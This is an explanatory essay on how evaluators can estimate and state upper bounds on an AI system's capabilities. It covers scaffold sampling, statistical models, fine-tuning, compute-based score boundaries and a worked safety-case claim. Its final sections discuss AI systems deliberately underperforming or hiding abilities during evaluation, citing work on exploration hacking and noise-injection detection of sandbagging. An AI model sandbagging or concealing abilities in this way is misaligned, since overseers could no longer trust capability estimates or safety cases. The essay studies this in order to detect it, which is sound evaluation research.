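In most of these cases, the higher score came from a method earlier evaluators had not tried. To estimate what such a method could add, evaluators have to compare methods instead of attempts. The running example has 2,000 attempts but only eight scaffolds, so the sample size for this estimate is eight.

### A sample of eight

Suppose eight more scaffolds are exchangeable with the first eight, meaning that every ranking of the sixteen is equally likely before anyone runs them. Each scaffold is then equally likely to be the best, so the new eight have a one-half chance of including it. Under the same assumption, a single new scaffold would have a one-in-nine chance of beating the first eight, and a hundred new ones would have a 93% chance of including one that does.

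Without a model of how scaffolds vary, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that a new scaffold has at most a 31% chance of beating the best score so far. The same reasoning gave a limit of 0.15% for a new attempt with the old scaffolds. Lowering the limit for a new scaffold to 5% would require testing 59 scaffolds in total, with about 34 attempts each if the total number of attempts stayed at 2,000.

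Real methods are rarely exchangeable. Later ones tend to be worse if evaluators try their most promising ideas first, but better if evaluators learn as they go. Eight variants of one design also count as fewer than eight independent methods. Exchangeability is nevertheless a common assumption. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes it in a statistical model of leaderboard scores, where some scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Evaluators cannot tell from such a scaffold's scores alone whether it is good in general or only suits that benchmark.

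### A two-level model

To say how far a new method might exceed the old ones, evaluators need a model with two sources of variation:

score of attempt j with method i = μ + mᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, mᵢ is the effect of the method, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of a single attempt. Repeating the same methods averages out the luck, but estimating how widely mᵢ varies requires trying more methods.

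Suppose the best scores of the eight scaffolds are 0.742, 0.728, 0.71, 0.69, 0.68, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.61. Their average is 0.68 and their standard deviation is 0.045. If the scaffolds were identical and all had the pooled tail, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.027. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.036 for differences between the scaffolds.

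The next table assumes that the best scores of old and new scaffolds follow the same bell curve. The upper limits allow for uncertainty in the curve's average and spread.

| New scaffolds, with 250 attempts each | Chance of beating 0.742, if exchangeable | Median best score | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 93% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If the fitted tail is right, another 2,000 attempts with the old scaffolds would have an upper limit of about 0.77. Using those attempts on eight new scaffolds instead would raise the limit to 0.83. Much of the increase comes from having so few scaffolds to learn from. If the evaluators knew the scaffolds' average and spread exactly, the limit would be 0.79.

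Eight scores are also far too few to check whether scores follow a bell curve. If most methods make little difference but a rare one raises the score a lot, as the step-by-step prompt did for arithmetic, the true limits are higher than the bell curve suggests. A bell curve also has no endpoint, so the limit keeps rising with the number of methods until it reaches a perfect score. A bound on untried methods therefore has to be stated with the number of methods it covers.

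Separating a method's effect on scores from luck takes repeated runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks by 0.267, or four tasks. But another tested model's score differed by 0.133 between two runs with the same scaffold, so part of the larger gap may be luck. *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs every model with every harness (scaffold) several times and splits the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and differences between runs.

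The interaction between method and model matters to evaluators who want to use the spread of method effects in one model to estimate the spread in another. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions from the model DeepSeek R1 restored substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter model. The same training helped the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions only slightly or made them worse, so testing only those versions could have led an evaluator to dismiss the method.

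### Fine-tuning as a stronger method

Evaluators can try one strong method, fine-tuning, instead of many weak ones. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights directly, so it can bring out abilities that no tested prompt reaches. If it barely improves on the best scaffold, that is some evidence that the model can't do much better. If it raises the best score in the running example from 0.742 to 0.82, the estimate from the scaffolds was too low.

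Researchers can test how much untried methods could add by using models with a known hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* used models trained to show certain abilities only when given a password. Fine-tuning worked best at recovering these abilities without the password, prompts with worked examples did moderately well, and steering the model's internal activity was ineffective. Mahran adds that prompting was enough for multiple-choice questions, but in one model only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code.

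According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, and then the higher score is weak evidence of what the original model could do. *Bits That Count* distinguishes teaching a new ability from eliciting an existing one by measuring how much generalizable information a model takes in during training. Where the ability already exists, a few bits from a single example can elicit a large share of the model's best performance. For a ceiling on misuse, the distinction may not matter, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model benefits either way. The description of the methods covered by the ceiling should then include how much training they allow.

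Fine-tuning can also miss abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training a model to imitate people may hold it back if it does best with an unusual strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent on human demonstrations could make it worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, avoids this problem only if the model happens to try the better strategy during training.

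### Borrowing from heavily trained tasks

Developers train models most intensively on tasks that software can score, such as programming and mathematics. This training probably brings out most of what a model can do on those tasks at the budgets used. More ability may remain hidden on messier work, such as running a small business. An evaluator can therefore assume that better elicitation would make the model as good at the messy work as it is at the heavily trained tasks.

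The comparison needs a common scale, such as how long each task would take a skilled person. Suppose a model reliably completes four-hour programming tasks but only one-hour business tasks. The evaluator would assume that it could also complete four-hour business tasks.

This is usually a cautious assumption, because training teaches skills specific to programming as well as revealing general ones. It fails if the model has more potential at the neglected task than at programming, or if an attacker uses a much larger token budget than the developer used in training. The assumption is more useful for checking a ceiling estimated from scaffolds than for setting one. If the scaffold estimate for business tasks is 90 minutes, the gap between that and four hours is a reason to put more effort into elicitation.

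### What other models reach with the same training compute

Evaluators can also compare a model's score with the scores of other models that used similar amounts of computing power in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. This assumes that pretraining largely determines what later methods can bring out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and infers that pretraining sets the true ceiling, because fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples brought a model up to the reasoning level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The result is good evidence that this ability was already present, but it doesn't rule out that much longer training could add others.

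In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high models' scores reach at each level of compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and ran more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the models were publicly available base models that many different teams had fine-tuned, so the data reflect far more elicitation methods than one evaluator could try.

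For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 0.98 quantile of the scores:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + L is the level at which the curve flattens. The fit penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so about 2% of models score above the curve. The next table gives the curve's height at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

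| Benchmark | Score at the boundary | Stable from one period to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Less so in the earliest comparison |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |

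To test stability, the researchers divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve in one period and checked it in the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of two points can mean that 4% of models exceeded the curve, twice the intended share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single constant that ignored compute.

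In a separate fit by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the mathematics boundary (the 0.98 quantile) for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% on the earliest date in the data to 94% on the latest, while the MMLU-Pro boundary rose from 15% to 52%. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, so the 53.9% in the table was probably far too low for later models. For the newly tested models, which ran up to March 2026, the old boundaries generally stayed above the best scores, with mathematics the main exception.

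*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives another reason to attach a date to any such boundary. It estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, though it calls the method quite unreliable. Some of that progress comes from better pretraining, which can't help a model that already exists, so the boundary's movement overstates how much an old model could still improve.

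Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided using the maximum score, because it rises with the number of models tested and one outlier can determine it. One fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but note that such spikes can come from overfitting to the benchmark or leaked answers. A 0.98 quantile is much less sensitive to these outliers, but it is not a ceiling, since about one model in fifty scores above it by design.

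The boundary is most useful for catching weak elicitation. Many teams have scored far above 35% on MATH Level 5 with systems trained on about 10²⁴ operations, so evaluators who get 35% from such a system should not report 40% as its limit. Without fine-tuning, models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, so further training has more room to raise those scores. The method is weaker for the most advanced closed models because few developers disclose their compute. On public leaderboards of such models, GPQA scores rose with compute, but mathematics scores showed no such pattern.

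### Can tests set an upper bound at all?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing within current practice can establish the ceiling of a system's capability, mainly because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a capability optimally. A system that fails a test may succeed after further training or with a new scaffold. They report that Project Naptime's rise from 5% to 100% came from a single model, GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 71% on its first attempt. They add that a system that has mastered only parts of a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt.

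Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators' failure to find a dangerous capability is in principle informative if they are better than attackers at finding such capabilities. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions of the model without safety training or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, but they lose it if attackers steal the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, especially when the attackers are governments.

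Redwood Research's post describes how a developer might account for methods not yet tried. A red team of a hundred full-time contractors would probably outmatch all the lone attackers it represents, but it could not match everything the research community will invent over several years. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and withdraw the model if they reveal dangerous capabilities. Once the weights are published, nobody can withdraw the model, so the upper bound on its capability has to cover future methods from the start.

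Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) partly agrees with Barnett and Thiergart. It says that evaluators can neither quantify how hard they tried nor put an upper limit on a model's capabilities, but Apollo expects that more people, money and time will close the gap. Others discussing the post accepted that no test suite will ever prove that a model cannot do something under any future method. But they thought evaluators could predict a range of capabilities for a given effort, such as a million dollars of elicitation over four years, and impose safeguards if the upper 95% limit crosses a danger threshold.

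The two-level model gives a useful limit if new scaffolds rarely add much to a well-tested AI system, because the model's spread is then small. If new scaffolds regularly double the score, a limit that accounts for this will be close to a perfect score. So far, larger budgets have barely changed the results on some benchmarks, while a new scaffold has changed them greatly on others.

A method for forecasting 95% limits also needs a track record. It would have to produce 29 limits in a row that hold, each against a serious attempt to beat it, before anyone could be 95% confident that the method fails less than 10% of the time.

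The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Barnett and Thiergart's objection defeats a bound that is presented as needing no assumptions. A probabilistic bound depends on assumptions, mainly that future methods will resemble past ones, and is only as credible as those assumptions. That resemblance is easier to defend for a known group of attackers over six months than for every possible user over ten years.

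### When the system does not cooperate

Mahran derives a related limit by considering which differences between inputs the system and the evaluator can each detect. A system that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both the same way, so a test that requires different answers will expose the weakness. But a system that can detect at least every difference the evaluator can is able to ignore some of them and answer exactly as a weaker system would. The evaluator then sees the same answers from both systems, and no further test of the unchanged system will tell them apart.

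In one of Mahran's examples, a judge reads only the final answers of worked solutions and cannot tell whether a system checks the reasoning. A second judge who reads the reasoning could see that a cooperative system does, but a system that hides this ability would still look weak to both judges. Mahran concludes that anyone making a safety case only from a system's behaviour has to assume that the system cooperates.

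The proof shows that such concealment is possible in principle, but not that any system would attempt it or could carry it out. The system would have to predict the weaker system's behavior and reproduce it exactly. The proof also doesn't cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the system. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an upper bound, but it identifies an assumption that every such bound needs.

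All the methods that estimate a ceiling from scores assume that a low score is a failed attempt to get a high one, but *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) shows that models can learn to underperform during elicitation, even when the elicitation consists of further training. If a system holds its scores down, any estimate based on them would be invalid, and more attempts would only narrow the interval around the wrong ceiling.

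Evaluators therefore need evidence from outside the scores. Mahran describes an experiment in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. Models working at their true level got worse as the noise increased, but models told to underperform improved in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability. Improvement under noise is a clear warning that a model is underperforming, but a lack of improvement is weaker evidence that it isn't, because on hard tasks the noise may destroy the ability first.

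### A claim that evaluators can defend

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption of adequate elicitation. A ceiling estimate needs the same treatment. To complete the running example, suppose that each attempt had a limit of two million tokens and that the evaluators ran the scaffolds in shuffled order. They regraded all hundred scores above 0.60 and a random 300 of the others, and found no errors. They also counted nine records, and a noise test showed no improvement. They could then make this claim:

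> The evaluators tested one fixed version of the system with eight scaffolds and 250 attempts on each, using up to two million tokens per attempt and no further training. The best score was 0.742. The hundred highest scores are correct, and with 95% confidence, the grader made errors in at most 1% of the rest, or 19 attempts. With the same scaffolds, the best of 20,000 further attempts should score about 0.77, and the score that one attempt in 20,000 passes has an upper 95% limit of about 0.85. Eight more scaffolds of the same kind, with 250 attempts on each, have an even chance of beating 0.742. The upper 95% limit on their best score is about 0.83, if the best scores of scaffolds follow a bell curve. The number of times an attempt set a new best score is close to the expected 8.2, and a tail fitted to the first 1,000 attempts correctly predicted the range for the best of the other 1,000.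 On the logit scale, the tail is not clearly different from one without a ceiling, so the evaluators claim no ceiling below a perfect score. These claims no longer hold if anyone changes or fine-tunes the model, raises the token limit, adds a new kind of tool or tries more than eight new scaffolds. They also fail if a top score proves wrong or evidence emerges that the system underperformed deliberately.

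This claim could support a safety case against attackers who stay within its conditions if danger begins at 0.90, but not if it begins at 0.80, even though no attempt has scored above 0.742. The number of new scaffolds should be based on an estimate of how many the attackers could try. If they could try a hundred, the upper limit rises to 0.90, and the safety case fails even if danger begins at 0.90.
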